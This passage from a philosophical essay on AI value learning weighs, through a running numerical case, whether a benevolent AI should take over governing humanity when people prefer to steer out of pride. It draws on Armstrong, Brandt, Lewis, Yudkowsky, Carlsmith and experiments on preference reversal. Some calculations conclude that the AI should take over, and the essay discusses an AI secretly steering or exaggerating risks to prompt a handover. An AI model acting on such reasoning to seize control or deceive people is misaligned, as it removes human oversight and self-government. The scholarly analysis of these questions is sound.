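If we leave out the fourth value for now and apply the third before the first, Maya's dislike of pride takes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 off the weight of her authorship wish, which drops from 0.6 to 0.2. The human-led future, in which welfare is 0.7, scores 0.8 × 0.7 for welfare plus 0.2 for authorship, or 0.76. The AI-led future scores 0.8 × 1.0 for welfare and nothing for authorship, or 0.80, so the AI should take over.

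With the fourth value included, Maya's endorsement adds 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the authorship wish ends at 0.55 and the human-led future scores 1.11. Her endorsement changes the answer, which is now that humans should steer.

Averaging over all orders gives a different result. In half of the orders, the dislike of pride comes after the authorship wish, too late to affect it. Without the endorsement, the wish averages (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.40, and the human-led future wins by 0.96 to 0.80. With the endorsement, the wish averages 0.575 and the human-led future scores 1.135, so the endorsement raises the winning score but doesn't change the choice.

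Maya may also suspect that she endorses the wish only because she is proud. This would be a fifth value, and it can have the same numbers as her dislike of pride (weight 0.5, endorsement of value 4: −0.8). If the AI starts at the top, the suspicion cuts the weight of her endorsement from 0.7 to 0.3. The endorsement then adds only 0.15 to the wish, which ends at 0.35, and humans still steer. The AI-led future scores 0.80 in every row of this table:

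| What Maya thinks of her wish | Authorship weight, starting at the top | Human-led future | Authorship weight, averaged over orders | Human-led future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes being moved by pride | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| She also endorses the wish | 0.55 | 1.11 | 0.575 | 1.135 |
| She also suspects the endorsement | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 1.10 |

Starting at the top seems the better method here. Maya's values aren't circular, so there is no need to average them. Averaging also halves the effect of her dislike of pride, and nothing about her attitude justifies that.

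The endorsement could change the answer only because the two futures were so close. They tie when the authorship weight is 0.24, and the wish had a weight of 0.20 without the endorsement. Even a very weak endorsement, with a weight of 0.08, would have been enough to tie them. This is also why Maya's suspicion makes so little difference. It would have to remove almost all of the endorsement's weight to put the AI back in charge.

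Maya's numbers can also be applied to the other people. Nora has no view about her wish, so its weight stays at 0.6. Edith endorses hers and has no reservations about pride, so its weight rises to 0.95. Rory dislikes pride and doesn't endorse his wish, so its weight falls to 0.2, and the AI should take over in his case. Tom is like Edith on some days and like Rory on others. Frankfurt thought there was no truth about where such a person stands, but Armstrong can still give Tom's wish a weight. The 2019 agenda describes a person's preferences at a particular moment and allows averaging over a longer period, which would give a weight of about 0.58 if the two kinds of day are equally common. Armstrong warns that a short period gives too much importance to passing urges, while a long one leaves more time for people's values to drift or be manipulated.

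Armstrong deliberately leaves open how to combine different people's utilities, though he mentions that they could be put on some plausible scale and added. For the earlier hundred people (forty like Edith, twenty like Rory, twenty-five like Nora and fifteen like Tom), adding would give the human-led future a higher total, about 122 to 80. This assumes that Edith's 0.95 and Rory's 0.2 are on the same scale, which nobody knows how to check.

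### Errors and vices

Armstrong says that preference synthesis will keep a person's factual errors out of the utility function, but that if the person is evil, the function will include that evil. Pride is closer to a vice than to a factual error, so the synthesis keeps the wish for humans to author their future.

To illustrate an error, Armstrong describes someone who wants to date a particular person because he thinks it will make him happy and respected. If he is wrong, the AI keeps "being happy" and "being respected" as his preferences and steers him away from the date. Armstrong treats the wish to be slim in the same way. The AI considers how someone would react to becoming slim but no healthier or happier, or to becoming healthier and happier but not slim. If she cares only about the health and happiness, the AI gives the wish to be slim a low weight.

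This test would remove a wish for authorship that rested on a false belief about human judgment or was only a means to feeling important. The people in the running case don't hold the false belief. If they would want to author their future even if it didn't make them feel more important, the AI would have nothing to replace their wish with.

Armstrong also notes that people who lose their justification for a value often find a new one and keep the value. Someone who opposed liposuction because humans have souls may stop believing in souls and then object that liposuction is unnatural. So when the AI corrects a false belief about human judgment, it can't assume that the person will also give up the wish for authorship. It has to predict whether she would keep the wish, and may find that, like Leo, she would soon have another reason for it.

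Maya's pride therefore matters only because *she* doesn't want to be moved by it. If she didn't mind, learning that her wish came from pride would change none of the numbers. Armstrong, like the waiter, counts the wish because she has it, not as evidence that human authorship is valuable. Debunkers will find this too lenient, since they think pride discredits the wish whatever Maya thinks of pride.

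For the same reason, the comparison with the two witnesses doesn't apply directly, but a related problem does. If Maya's pride intensifies both her wish and her endorsement of it, the calculation counts the same pride twice, once in the 0.6 and again in the 0.7. The 2019 agenda has the AI group similar preferences before combining them, which would keep two versions of the same wish from being counted twice. It probably wouldn't do the same for a wish and its endorsement, because the agenda treats them as different kinds of thing. The only check would then be Maya's own suspicion, which a proud person may never have.

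### Preferences about the method

Armstrong lets people's views about how an AI should do the calculation change the calculation itself. A philosopher, for example, might want higher-order preferences to count for more. If Maya wanted hers to count double, the endorsement would matter even more, because her wish would end at 0.5 with it and at zero without it.

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) describes a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot has several preferences about objects on the conveyor belt, but also a meta-preference that only the bins should matter. The meta-preference is stronger than the belt preferences, so it removes them completely. Another preference is about the method for combining preferences, and it reduces the weight of any preference that the robot expresses inconsistently. The final utility function blends the standard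 method with the one the robot prefers. The designer has to give the standard method a weight too, which the robot's preferences don't determine.

Preferences about the method may influence how the AI combines preferences, but not dictate the result. For example, people may ask the AI to give simple preferences extra weight, but not to make the final utility function simple. In the running case, they could ask it to give more weight to their considered attitudes, but not to ensure that human authorship wins. The difference may be small in practice, because Armstrong guesses that most people with strong views about the method would hold them in order to help some particular value, and anyone who has seen Maya's numbers will know which method helps theirs.

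### Wanting to have done it oneself

Adding up weights may be the wrong way to treat the authorship wish. Armstrong distinguishes preferences about the world from *identity preferences*, which are about the sort of person one is. For instance, he wants to understand black holes himself, which is separate from his wish that some human understand them.

*Gratification: a useful concept, maybe new* describes closely related preferences, which Armstrong calls *gratifications*. They are preferences about how something happens rather than about the outcome. For example, he likes to win games with an ingenious strategy of his own, and when a group he belongs to finds a great solution, he would rather it were his. His informal test is whether a person is tempted to answer a question about her behavior with "I did it my way!"

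The wish for humans to author their future easily passes this test if "we" replaces "I". Armstrong says that nearly all gratifications are identity preferences, but that a ritual doesn't fit the category perfectly if a person also values what the others do in it. Human authorship is more like the ritual, since each person's part in it is tiny.

Armstrong combines the two kinds of preference differently. If he cares about reducing poverty and about preventing human extinction, he is content to add the two and put all his effort wherever it does the most good. But he also wants to be generous and to read interesting books, and he would complain if he never read again, however generous he became. For preferences like these he proposes a smoothed minimum, which is an average that leans toward whichever score is lower. With equal weights, the smoothed minimum of two scores *a* and *b* is:

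(*a*·e^(−*a*) + *b*·e^(−*b*)) / (e^(−*a*) + e^(−*b*))

If authorship scores 1 when humans steer and 0 when the AI does, the human-led future scores 0.7 for medicine and 1 for authorship, which gives a smoothed minimum of about 0.83. The AI-led future scores 1 for medicine and 0 for authorship, which gives about 0.27. The human-led future wins comfortably because excellent medicine can't make up for a complete lack of authorship.

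Under this method, Maya's endorsement isn't needed. Armstrong is also reluctant to let disapproval remove an identity preference. He suggests that disapproval might instead raise the preference's zero point, so that a person counts as already having more of the thing. With a strict minimum instead of the smoothed one, Rory's shame would have to raise the zero point by more than 0.7 before the AI could take over. This is a strange way to treat Rory, because he wants to be rid of his wish and the method would protect it as part of who he is.

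The toy model contains an even closer parallel to the running case. A second robot joins the first at the conveyor belt. Beforehand, the first robot says it doesn't matter which of them does the sorting. Halfway through, it strongly prefers to sort until it has done at least as much as the other, and then it is indifferent again. If the robot has a strong meta-preference for going by its later preferences, Armstrong has the AI correct the robot's ignorance. The AI knows that the robot will mind doing less than the other, even though the robot expects not to, so it uses the smoothed minimum. Similarly, an AI might find that people who cheerfully vote for a handover would be miserable afterward.

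Even so, Armstrong writes that people sacrifice their gratifications as outcomes become more important. He still sometimes avoids stepping on the cracks in the sidewalk, but presumably not when he is running to get a doctor. A war that the AI would have prevented is an important outcome, yet a minimum would protect authorship however bad the war was. Armstrong would ultimately let the person's own rate of exchange decide how the AI combines her preferences. The people in the running case have already revealed something about their own rate, since they know both scores and still want to steer.

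### No fact fixes the weights

Nobody could look inside Maya's head and find the number 0.6. Armstrong agrees, and says he is constructing a utility function rather than discovering one. He accepts that this involves some arbitrary choices, but hopes they won't matter much. A person who strongly prefers that nobody kill everyone will get a utility function that rules this out, whichever version of the method the AI uses.

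This is a good answer to someone who fears a catastrophe, but it doesn't help with the running case, where most people could live with either future. The choice there depends on whether the AI starts at the top or averages, whether it adds scores or takes a minimum, and how much weight Maya gives to welfare. If that weight were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the future in which humans steer would win by 0.62 to 0.60 even without her endorsement. A method that aims to be adequate can avoid terrible outcomes and still be too imprecise to choose between two tolerable ones.

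Steiner, in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* (2019), objects that the method has too many hand-designed parts. Researchers once wrote rules by hand for computers to recognize images, and did much better when they used large models with a lot of computing power. Steiner compares the agenda to a dam blueprint drawn by someone who hasn't yet studied water and concrete, and thinks it would be better to first find out how an AI could represent people the way they represent one another.

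Steiner is particularly worried about meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. A commenter replied that an AI could find cases where different readings of a person's values conflict and ask her about those. Steiner doubted that her answers would be reliable. People sometimes say foolish things about remote situations to preserve their self-image, and proud people asked about a cleverer ruler might well do this.

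But distrusting meta-preferences doesn't help the AI's side in Maya's case. If the AI ignores all of them, it ignores her dislike of pride along with her endorsement of the wish. The wish then keeps its original weight of 0.6, and human steering wins by 1.16 to 0.80. To get the opposite result, someone would have to count her dislike of pride while ignoring her endorsement.

### Fixing values too early

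Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, objected in his exchanges with Armstrong that some things may be good whatever people think, and that many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences. An AI that built its goals out of those could waste most of the universe's resources. Dai would worry less if the AI started from a careful philosopher such as William MacAskill. But MacAskill wants to work out his values by doing philosophy, so the AI would have to learn to do philosophy, and nobody knows how to teach it. Dai thought only a race to build powerful AI could justify locking in people's values before anyone had solved this problem.

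Armstrong replied that he would give preferences more weight than meta-preferences when the meta-preferences were terrible. He would defer to a theory of what is good if someone had compelling reasons to accept it, but he thought this very unlikely. He expects values to become fixed before long anyway, once people can modify their own minds, and he would rather begin with an adequate set of values than let them drift until they happen to settle.

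That reply is less convincing for the authorship wish than for most values. Suppose the AI fixes Maya's utility function today, with authorship weighted at 0.55. Thirty years later her pride has faded, and she and everyone else would like to accept the AI's offer. An AI that still maximizes the old function would refuse to take over, so humans would be in charge of everything except whether to stay in charge. In the 2019 agenda, Armstrong recognizes that many people want their values to go on developing, but he doesn't say how to allow this without letting values drift at random.

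### Whether preferences are the right unit

Greta and Leo both want humans to steer, and each could have an authorship weight of 0.6. But Greta would object to a book of rules that ran the world just as well as the AI, and Leo wouldn't. An AI that knew only their weights couldn't work out how either of them would respond to the book.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a general problem with preferences. A preference only ranks one option above another. People construct their preferences from reasons and from richer concepts such as honesty or health, and an AI that doesn't know the reasons will probably guess wrong about new options. The paper suggests modeling a human decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by several standards, tries to weigh those standards against each other, and then decides.

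The second stage can fail. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, yet deny that they are equally good. This closely resembles the choice between 0.7 and 1.0. Some people facing that choice may have no rate of exchange between authorship and welfare, so an AI that assigned them one would be deciding for them.

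Armstrong wants a utility function mainly because it tends to stay the same when an agent modifies itself, whereas inconsistent preferences may not. Supporters of utility functions add that a trader can exploit an agent without one by leading it through a series of swaps that leave it worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. So an AI doesn't need to fill every gap in Maya's preferences before it can serve her.

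Armstrong could reply that his method already includes some of people's reasons. Greta's belief that people should learn from their own mistakes would be a value in its own right, and would endorse both human authorship and the aliens' right to manage their own affairs. That would work for Greta, but only because the AI had found out her reasons, which is what the critics want it to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score is good enough for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people don't mind trading price against quality, but choosing who should govern humanity is not a narrow task.

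They would align AI systems with standards suited to each system's role, negotiated by everyone affected. A good assistant advises people and doesn't take over from them, so this proposal favors human steering in the running case. But the AI's role is what is in dispute there, and if people negotiate that role, they are already exercising the authorship they want to keep. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) also questions the assumption that an AI that matches people's preferences thereby shares their values.

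### What became of the idea

By 2022 Armstrong was working mostly on a problem that comes before the weighing. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he describes "model splintering", in which the concepts behind a goal break down. For example, physicists once explained light with an invisible substance called the ether. When they gave it up, they could keep some of the physics that had relied on it, but had to fit it into a new framework. Armstrong thinks this approach has already changed the aim of AI safety, from aligning AI with people's actual, if idealized, values to having an AI construct reasonable extensions of them.

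"Humans decide" could splinter too. Today it is fairly clear whether a parliament or a machine wrote a law. It would be less clear if every voter had an AI adviser that explained the options, predicted which one she would regret least and drafted her letter to the newspaper. An AI could know that Maya's wish for humans to author their future has a weight of exactly 0.55 and still not know whether a future with such advisers would satisfy it.

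The more recent *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats endorsement as a constraint on the whole course of events rather than a weight on a single wish. The test is whether people looking back from some later date would accept how things went, or would prefer a change that had been readily available. What Maya says about her pride today would then matter less than what she thinks in thirty years. A human-led future could fail if she came to regret the disease, and an AI-led future could pass if she had grown used to the AI. The result would depend on which date the AI chose, and on whether she was content by then only because she had adjusted her wishes to what she could get.

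## Whether the wish would survive better-informed reflection

Advocates of idealized reflection treat people's endorsement of the authorship wish only as evidence, though usually good evidence, of what they would want if they were better informed. On this view, if people would drop the wish after learning more and thinking longer, an AI should go by the attitude they would reach. Similarly, a waiter should not bring a customer the fish she ordered if the kitchen left it out overnight, because she would want something else if she knew.

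Suppose an AI starts with even odds that people would still want to author their future after better-informed reflection. It estimates that 90 percent of people who would keep a wish like this endorse it today, as do 45 percent of those who would drop it. When the AI learns that people endorse the wish, the chance that they would keep it rises to about 67 percent. The suspicion that their endorsement comes from pride weakens it less as evidence that they would keep the wish than as evidence that human authorship is valuable, because pride that produces an endorsement today may well produce one in ten years.

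Learning where a desire came from sometimes changes a person's mind. In "On the limits of idealized values" (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice. The people in the running case already know that their wish comes from pride, and they have kept it. Only some further fact, or a better state of mind, could overturn it. Richard Brandt, David Lewis and Eliezer Yudkowsky each described what that state of mind might be.

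### Brandt's repeated exposure to the facts

Brandt, an American moral philosopher, proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire. In his test for a rational desire, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy", a person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can, at moments when they could affect what she wants. A desire is rational if it would survive this process, and irrational otherwise.

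Brandt's treatment resembles conditioning. Suppose a boy came to want to be a judge because adults smiled whenever he mentioned it. Twenty years later, he pictures the actual work every day, with its backlogs and boundary disputes, and no one is there to approve. The idea slowly loses its appeal. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt wanted only facts and logic to have this effect. He excluded the influence of admired people, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and even artificial relaxation, because they could introduce values.

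To test her wish for authorship, Edith might spend an hour every evening either watching patients with the disease the AI would have cured or following an ordinary family through a week under the AI. Someone would also keep reminding her that she wants to steer because she is proud, but this fact would be treated like any other. Brandt counted information as relevant if it would change what a person wants. Hearing about her pride once didn't change what Edith wants, but hearing about it every day for a year might.

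Brandt described four common ways for a desire to go wrong. It can rest on a false belief, come from other people's attitudes instead of experience, generalize from untypical cases, or be far too strong because of some early deprivation. In the running case, Edith has no false beliefs about the two scores, but her wish could have any of the other faults. She may have absorbed it from stories about independence without ever having enjoyed governing anything. She may be thinking of colonial governors, who are a poor guide to a ruler that achieves 1.0. Or her wish may be too strong because an older brother decided everything for her until she was sixteen. Brandt doesn't list pride itself as a fault, so a proud wish that survives knowledge of the facts is as rational as any other.

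Brandt's test makes it too easy for a stubborn desire to pass. He accepted that people learn some desires so early and so firmly that nothing will extinguish them, and he counted these as rational. Sennett replies that the same would be true of an alcoholic's desire to drink after he has lost his family, his job and his friends. Edith has been proud of human cleverness since she was seven, so her wish may survive for no better reason than the alcoholic's does. Sennett suggests sorting desires into three groups instead of two. Facts would weaken the irrational ones, create or strengthen the rational ones, and leave the rest unchanged. If the evenings of film left Edith's wish unchanged, it would be neither rational nor irrational, and the AI would have learned only that the wish is hard to change.

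Harmless desires may also fail the test. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that a man who vividly pictured his companions' insides might lose his taste for dining in company, but this would hardly show that the taste was irrational. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Brandt himself worried that almost any learned desire might turn out to be irrational. The same work argues that he confused conditioning with reasoning, so his test can identify psychologically healthy desires but not rational ones. An AI may well want to know whether Edith's pride is healthy, but even a healthy wish could be a bad reason to let a disease continue for forty years.

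### Lewis's imaginative acquaintance

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean desiring to desire it, and ideal conditions to mean the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. On this view, human authorship is a value if people would want to want it after imagining as fully as they could what it involves.

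Edith already wants to want humans to author their future, so she has the attitude Lewis was looking for, but not yet the acquaintance he also required. Frankfurt used a similar attitude to explain what makes a desire a person's own, whereas Lewis used it to explain what makes something valuable. His account therefore has to deal with the doctor who wants to crave a drug only to understand his patients, and who doesn't value the drug. Similarly, if Edith wanted to keep her wish only because it gets her out of the house to vote, her endorsement wouldn't show that she values human authorship.

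The people in the running case believe the scores of 1.0 and 0.7 roughly as a man who has never been to the Sahara believes it is hot. He can still be astonished by the heat when he arrives. They may never have imagined being a mother whose son is dying of a disease the AI would have cured before he was born, or being forty under the AI, with healthy children and an interesting job, in a country that votes only on its national flower.

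Lewis asks people to understand what each future would be like. He doesn't ask them to repeat the exercise until a desire wears out, which makes his test less like conditioning. But after an hour with the dying boy's mother, Edith will find it hard to give much attention to self-government. A test that relies on imagination will tend to favor whatever is easier to picture, and here one boy's death is easier to picture than human authorship spread over eight billion people and several centuries. Edith could try to correct for this by imagining a particular town that argues for years about a bridge, builds it in the wrong place, and loves it anyway.

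Lewis thought that by "we" a speaker means herself and people with similar dispositions, so values can differ between groups. Suppose that after imagining the alternatives, Edith still wants to want human authorship, while Rory doesn't. Then human authorship is a value for people like Edith but not for the two of them together, and Lewis's account gives no answer for an AI that serves them both. Everyone in the running case endorses the wish today, but some of them might stop once they had imagined the alternatives.

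### Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should first work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. It should then act where those wishes agree.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this he would ask for box B, so in a sense he already wants it. The condition about thinking faster covers cases in which Fred has the facts but needs another week to see what follows from them. Yudkowsky added the condition about growing up together because people don't form their views in isolation, and other people's company can make them kinder.

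The condition about the people we wish we were matters most for pride. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. An AI reads his mind and finds that he hates Steve and has invented this reason. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and the AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred would want on reflection.

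Rory resembles Fred because he disapproves of the motive behind his own wish. An AI following this proposal would probably leave out Rory's wish for human authorship. But Edith doesn't disapprove of pride or pretend to have a nobler motive, so the reasoning about Fred doesn't apply to her unless the AI predicts that she will come to disapprove of it. The fact that her wish comes from pride isn't enough reason to leave it out. Yudkowsky says that everything people value has a physical explanation, and that having one "does not devalue" it.

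He also describes three things that can make an extrapolation less trustworthy. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much a person contradicts themselves, as Tom does about wanting humans to steer. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree, at medium distance they would need a long education first, and at long distance they would not understand the result.

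Yudkowsky thinks people who help each other should stay close to what the other person already wants. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. The people in the running case have heard the argument about pride and still disagree, so by this rule a human friend would have to drop the subject. But Yudkowsky thinks an AI needs different precautions. If Fred angrily orders a genie to stop warning him and grant a fatal wish, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between a genie that obeys and a bullet.

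Yudkowsky would require more agreement before an AI pushes people toward a particular future than before it holds them back from one. If our distant descendants were likely to adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that would probably be a good reason to stop people from destroying all the cheesecake, but not to make them eat it. By this rule, if some remote version of Edith thought human authorship worthless and couldn't explain why, an AI shouldn't take over on her word. But the AI is supposed to listen carefully to warnings, and the same Edith might beg people not to let the disease run for another forty years. Later in the paper, Yudkowsky had second thoughts, and would build these rules in from the start only if they didn't make it too hard to correct the programmers' first attempt.

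One aim of his proposal is to keep humankind "in charge of its own destiny." He hoped that people would one day vote directly, once they were wise enough for their decisions to match what they would want on reflection. If people turned out not to want an AI to act on their extrapolated wishes, the AI would replace itself with something they did want, or shut down. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he recalls that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf, so he evidently feels some of the wish to author the future himself. Critics object that an AI that extrapolates people's wishes has already taken over the choice.

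### What the people have left to learn

The people in the running case know the scores and the cause of their wish, but not what living under the AI is like, and they may not be able to learn that from a description. The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the term "transformative experience" for experiences, such as becoming a parent, that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they want. Living under a benevolent AI could be one of these.

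They could try AI government on a small scale. Suppose a province of two million people lets the AI govern for twenty years, and at the end 80 percent want it to continue. Unlike Edith, these people know what living under it is like. But they have also had twenty years to adapt their wishes to it, like Elster's fox, and the youngest have never known anything else. It would help if some of them then governed themselves for five years and compared the two. Even their comparison might depend on the order, since people often judge a new arrangement by what they miss about the old one.

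The people could also learn what they will think later. If the AI predicted that most of them would regret steering by age seventy, many would take that seriously today. But predicted reactions are hard to use as evidence. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including by interracial marriage. Their horror wouldn't have shown that anything was wrong with the later America. Likewise, people living contentedly under the AI may be well off despite Edith's horror at them, and she may still have been right to refuse.

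### Choosing how to idealize

Brandt, Lewis and Yudkowsky describe different kinds of reflection, and Edith might not end up with the same attitude after each. Carlsmith argues that this is a deep problem for the view that a person ought to value whatever an idealized version of her would value, because someone has to decide which idealized version counts.

We could pick a procedure that seems right for anybody, such as giving the person full information. Carlsmith imagines that to hold it all, he would have to become a being with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, but it can't explain why to the ordinary Carlsmith except by comparing them to abstract jazz. He could instead create a world of happy puppies, and he understands what is good about that. He can't tell whether the being has discovered something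 precious or gone wrong. Edith would be in the same position if a galaxy-sized Edith found the question of who steers the future as quaint as we find medieval disputes about who sits nearest the king.

Even with full information, the order in which Edith learned things might affect whether she kept her wish. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether reading it would be an education or a kind of brainwashing, and if he reads it, he will be sure afterward that it was an education. Edith might read an independence fighter's memoirs one month and a doctor's diary the next. If she would keep her wish after reading them in one order and drop it after reading them in the other, the facts alone don't determine her reflective view.

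We could also let each person choose the way of reflecting she trusts. Edith might choose a month of long walks with friends, and Rory a monastery. This respects their differences, but it assumes that they can't be mistaken about how to reflect. Tom, who can't decide whether he is glad of his pride, may be just as unable to decide between the walks and the monastery.

Using whatever procedure the idealized Edith would choose is circular, because we would need the procedure to find her. It also doesn't help much if the person a procedure produces approves of it, since a competent brainwasher could make his victims grateful for the brainwashing. And whenever Carlsmith specifies a procedure, such as ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, he wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies.

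The procedures may mostly agree. Carlsmith is confident that no remotely plausible version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks, so he can safely call that a mistake. In the running case, the procedures would probably all agree that the disease is bad. It is less clear that they would agree on how to trade authorship against welfare. Suppose an AI simulates Edith going through a hundred reasonable procedures, and she keeps her wish in fifty-eight of them. That majority may only reflect which hundred someone chose, since another equally reasonable hundred might have given forty-two.

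Carlsmith concludes that a person can treat her idealized selves as advisers but must still decide how far to listen to them. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you," he writes. This view suits the authorship wish unusually well because it leaves people to choose their values as well as their future. One reader added that the more certain people are of their values, the more they risk by deferring to a procedure they don't fully understand. Edith has that reason for caution, but she can hear her advisers out without obeying them. If ninety-five of the hundred simulated Ediths dropped the wish after one afternoon on the ward, she would be foolish not to spend an afternoon there.

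### Values and aspirations in place of preferences

Some recent proposals try to find people's better attitudes without simulating a better-informed person. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems and institutions to serve people's values, which they distinguish from tastes, fads and addictions. They object that anyone who corrects preferences for missing information has to decide what counts as full information, which the preferences themselves don't settle.

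Their main example is a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about difficult choices. It asks what they pay attention to when they choose, and treats those criteria as their values unless they are only means to something else. One question was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants at first wanted it to tell her that the Bible forbids abortion. On reflection, they cared about whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value over another, and the researchers combined these judgments into a graph to find the values that people considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is a high figure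 for such divisive subjects, but people can agree that a process is fair even if it is wrong about what is wise.

If the model interviewed Edith about human authorship, she might say that she pays attention to whether humans come first. Her endorsement would not give this value extra weight. Other participants would probably think a person grows wiser by moving on from it, for example to caring whether people answer for their own mistakes. The wish for humans to steer could then survive because this second value supports it. Greta and Leo would both name the second value sincerely, but Leo's concern for responsibility disappears whenever nobody cleverer is involved, and the interview alone might not reveal this difference.

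Edelman and colleagues also suggest that AI representatives could use such graphs to negotiate for people when decisions must be made quickly. An AI might represent Edith's values perfectly and still leave her nothing to decide.

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose training AI systems on what people aspire to instead of what they reward in the moment. People say they want honest answers, for example, but tend to give higher ratings to an AI that agrees with them. They also propose a floor that no preference can override, under which an AI should aim to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

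Their test is more lenient towards a wish that comes from pride than their subtitle suggests. They think an AI should accommodate a disagreement about values, such as growth against conservation, if no external benchmark shows that one side is straightforwardly correct and the AI can serve either side without violating the floor. The two scores are a benchmark for how well people's lives go, but not for how much of that people should give up for authorship. The people in the running case have their facts right, and nothing about steering is dishonest or unlawful, so their wish seems to qualify. If pride led them to deny the forecasts, the AI would have to correct them, however warmly they endorsed the denial.

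The honesty requirement also protects people who have the wish. Kazeev and Phan warn that an AI trained only to produce good outcomes would learn to tell useful lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's chances so that patients keep taking it. They forbid such lies no matter how much good would result, even if idealized humanity would approve, which is one of their disagreements with Yudkowsky. So the AI couldn't secretly steer while people believed the 1.0 was their own work, and it couldn't exaggerate the disease to frighten them into a handover.

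### When someone points out a flaw in a preference

Experiments on smaller matters give some idea of how people react when they learn that something may be wrong with a preference. The statistician Leonard Savage once found such a flaw in himself. He considered two choices, adapted from the economist Maurice Allais:

1. Either $500,000 for certain, or a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
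2. Either an 11 percent chance of $500,000, or a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000.

Like many people, Savage wanted the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. Then he pictured each gamble as a hundred numbered tickets. In each choice, eighty-nine tickets pay the same whichever option he picks, so he thought they shouldn't affect his decision. The other eleven offer the same alternatives both times, either $500,000 on all eleven or $2,500,000 on ten and nothing on one. Savage changed his second choice and said he had corrected an error.

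In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave students problems of this kind, showed them written arguments for and against Savage's rule, and let them choose again. Most of the students who had broken the rule kept breaking it. Like Edith, who understands that she is proud, these students understood their supposed flaw, but they didn't regard it as a flaw.

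In "When Choices Are Mistakes" (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked participants which rules they wanted their own decisions to follow, with money at stake. The participants then chose between lotteries. If a choice broke a rule they had picked, the researchers pointed this out and let them change the choice, give up the rule or leave the conflict alone. Many wanted to follow the standard rules of rational choice, and many revised their choices to fit, which was more common than giving up the rules.

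The two results are compatible, because Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had chosen the standard they then failed to meet. Maya has a standard like that, because she doesn't want to be moved by pride, and so does Rory. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment suggests that people like Maya and Rory might give up the authorship wish once they saw the conflict. Edith has no such standard, so she is more like Slovic and Tversky's students.

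Studies of the experience machine raise a different doubt about endorsement. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people whatever experiences they like, and he expected most people to refuse it because they want to live in contact with reality. Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the scenario by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could stay or leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 percent wanted to stay. When he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent wanted to stay, and when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half did. De Brigard concluded that people who refuse Nozick's machine may largely be attached to the life they already have.

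Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84 percent of his participants refused to enter the experience machine in a scenario close to Nozick's. He then wrote a version meant to remove attachment to the status quo, in which participants chose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. They divided almost evenly. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that people were much more willing to take a pill with similar effects than to enter the machine, so some of the reluctance was about the machine itself.

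Humans are in control now, so some of what seems like pride in authorship may be attachment to the status quo. Edith can check this by reversing the running case. Suppose the AI has governed for a century at 1.0 and offers to hand control back to humans at 0.7. If she would accept, attachment to the status quo doesn't explain her wish for human authorship, but if she would refuse, that wish is weaker than she thought.

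### Testing the wish directly

None of these experiments is about who should run the world. A direct test would first have to separate the wish for authorship from fear of the AI and from doubts about the forecasts. Participants could explain in their own words what the two scores mean, and researchers could exclude the answers of anyone who secretly expects the AI to become hostile.

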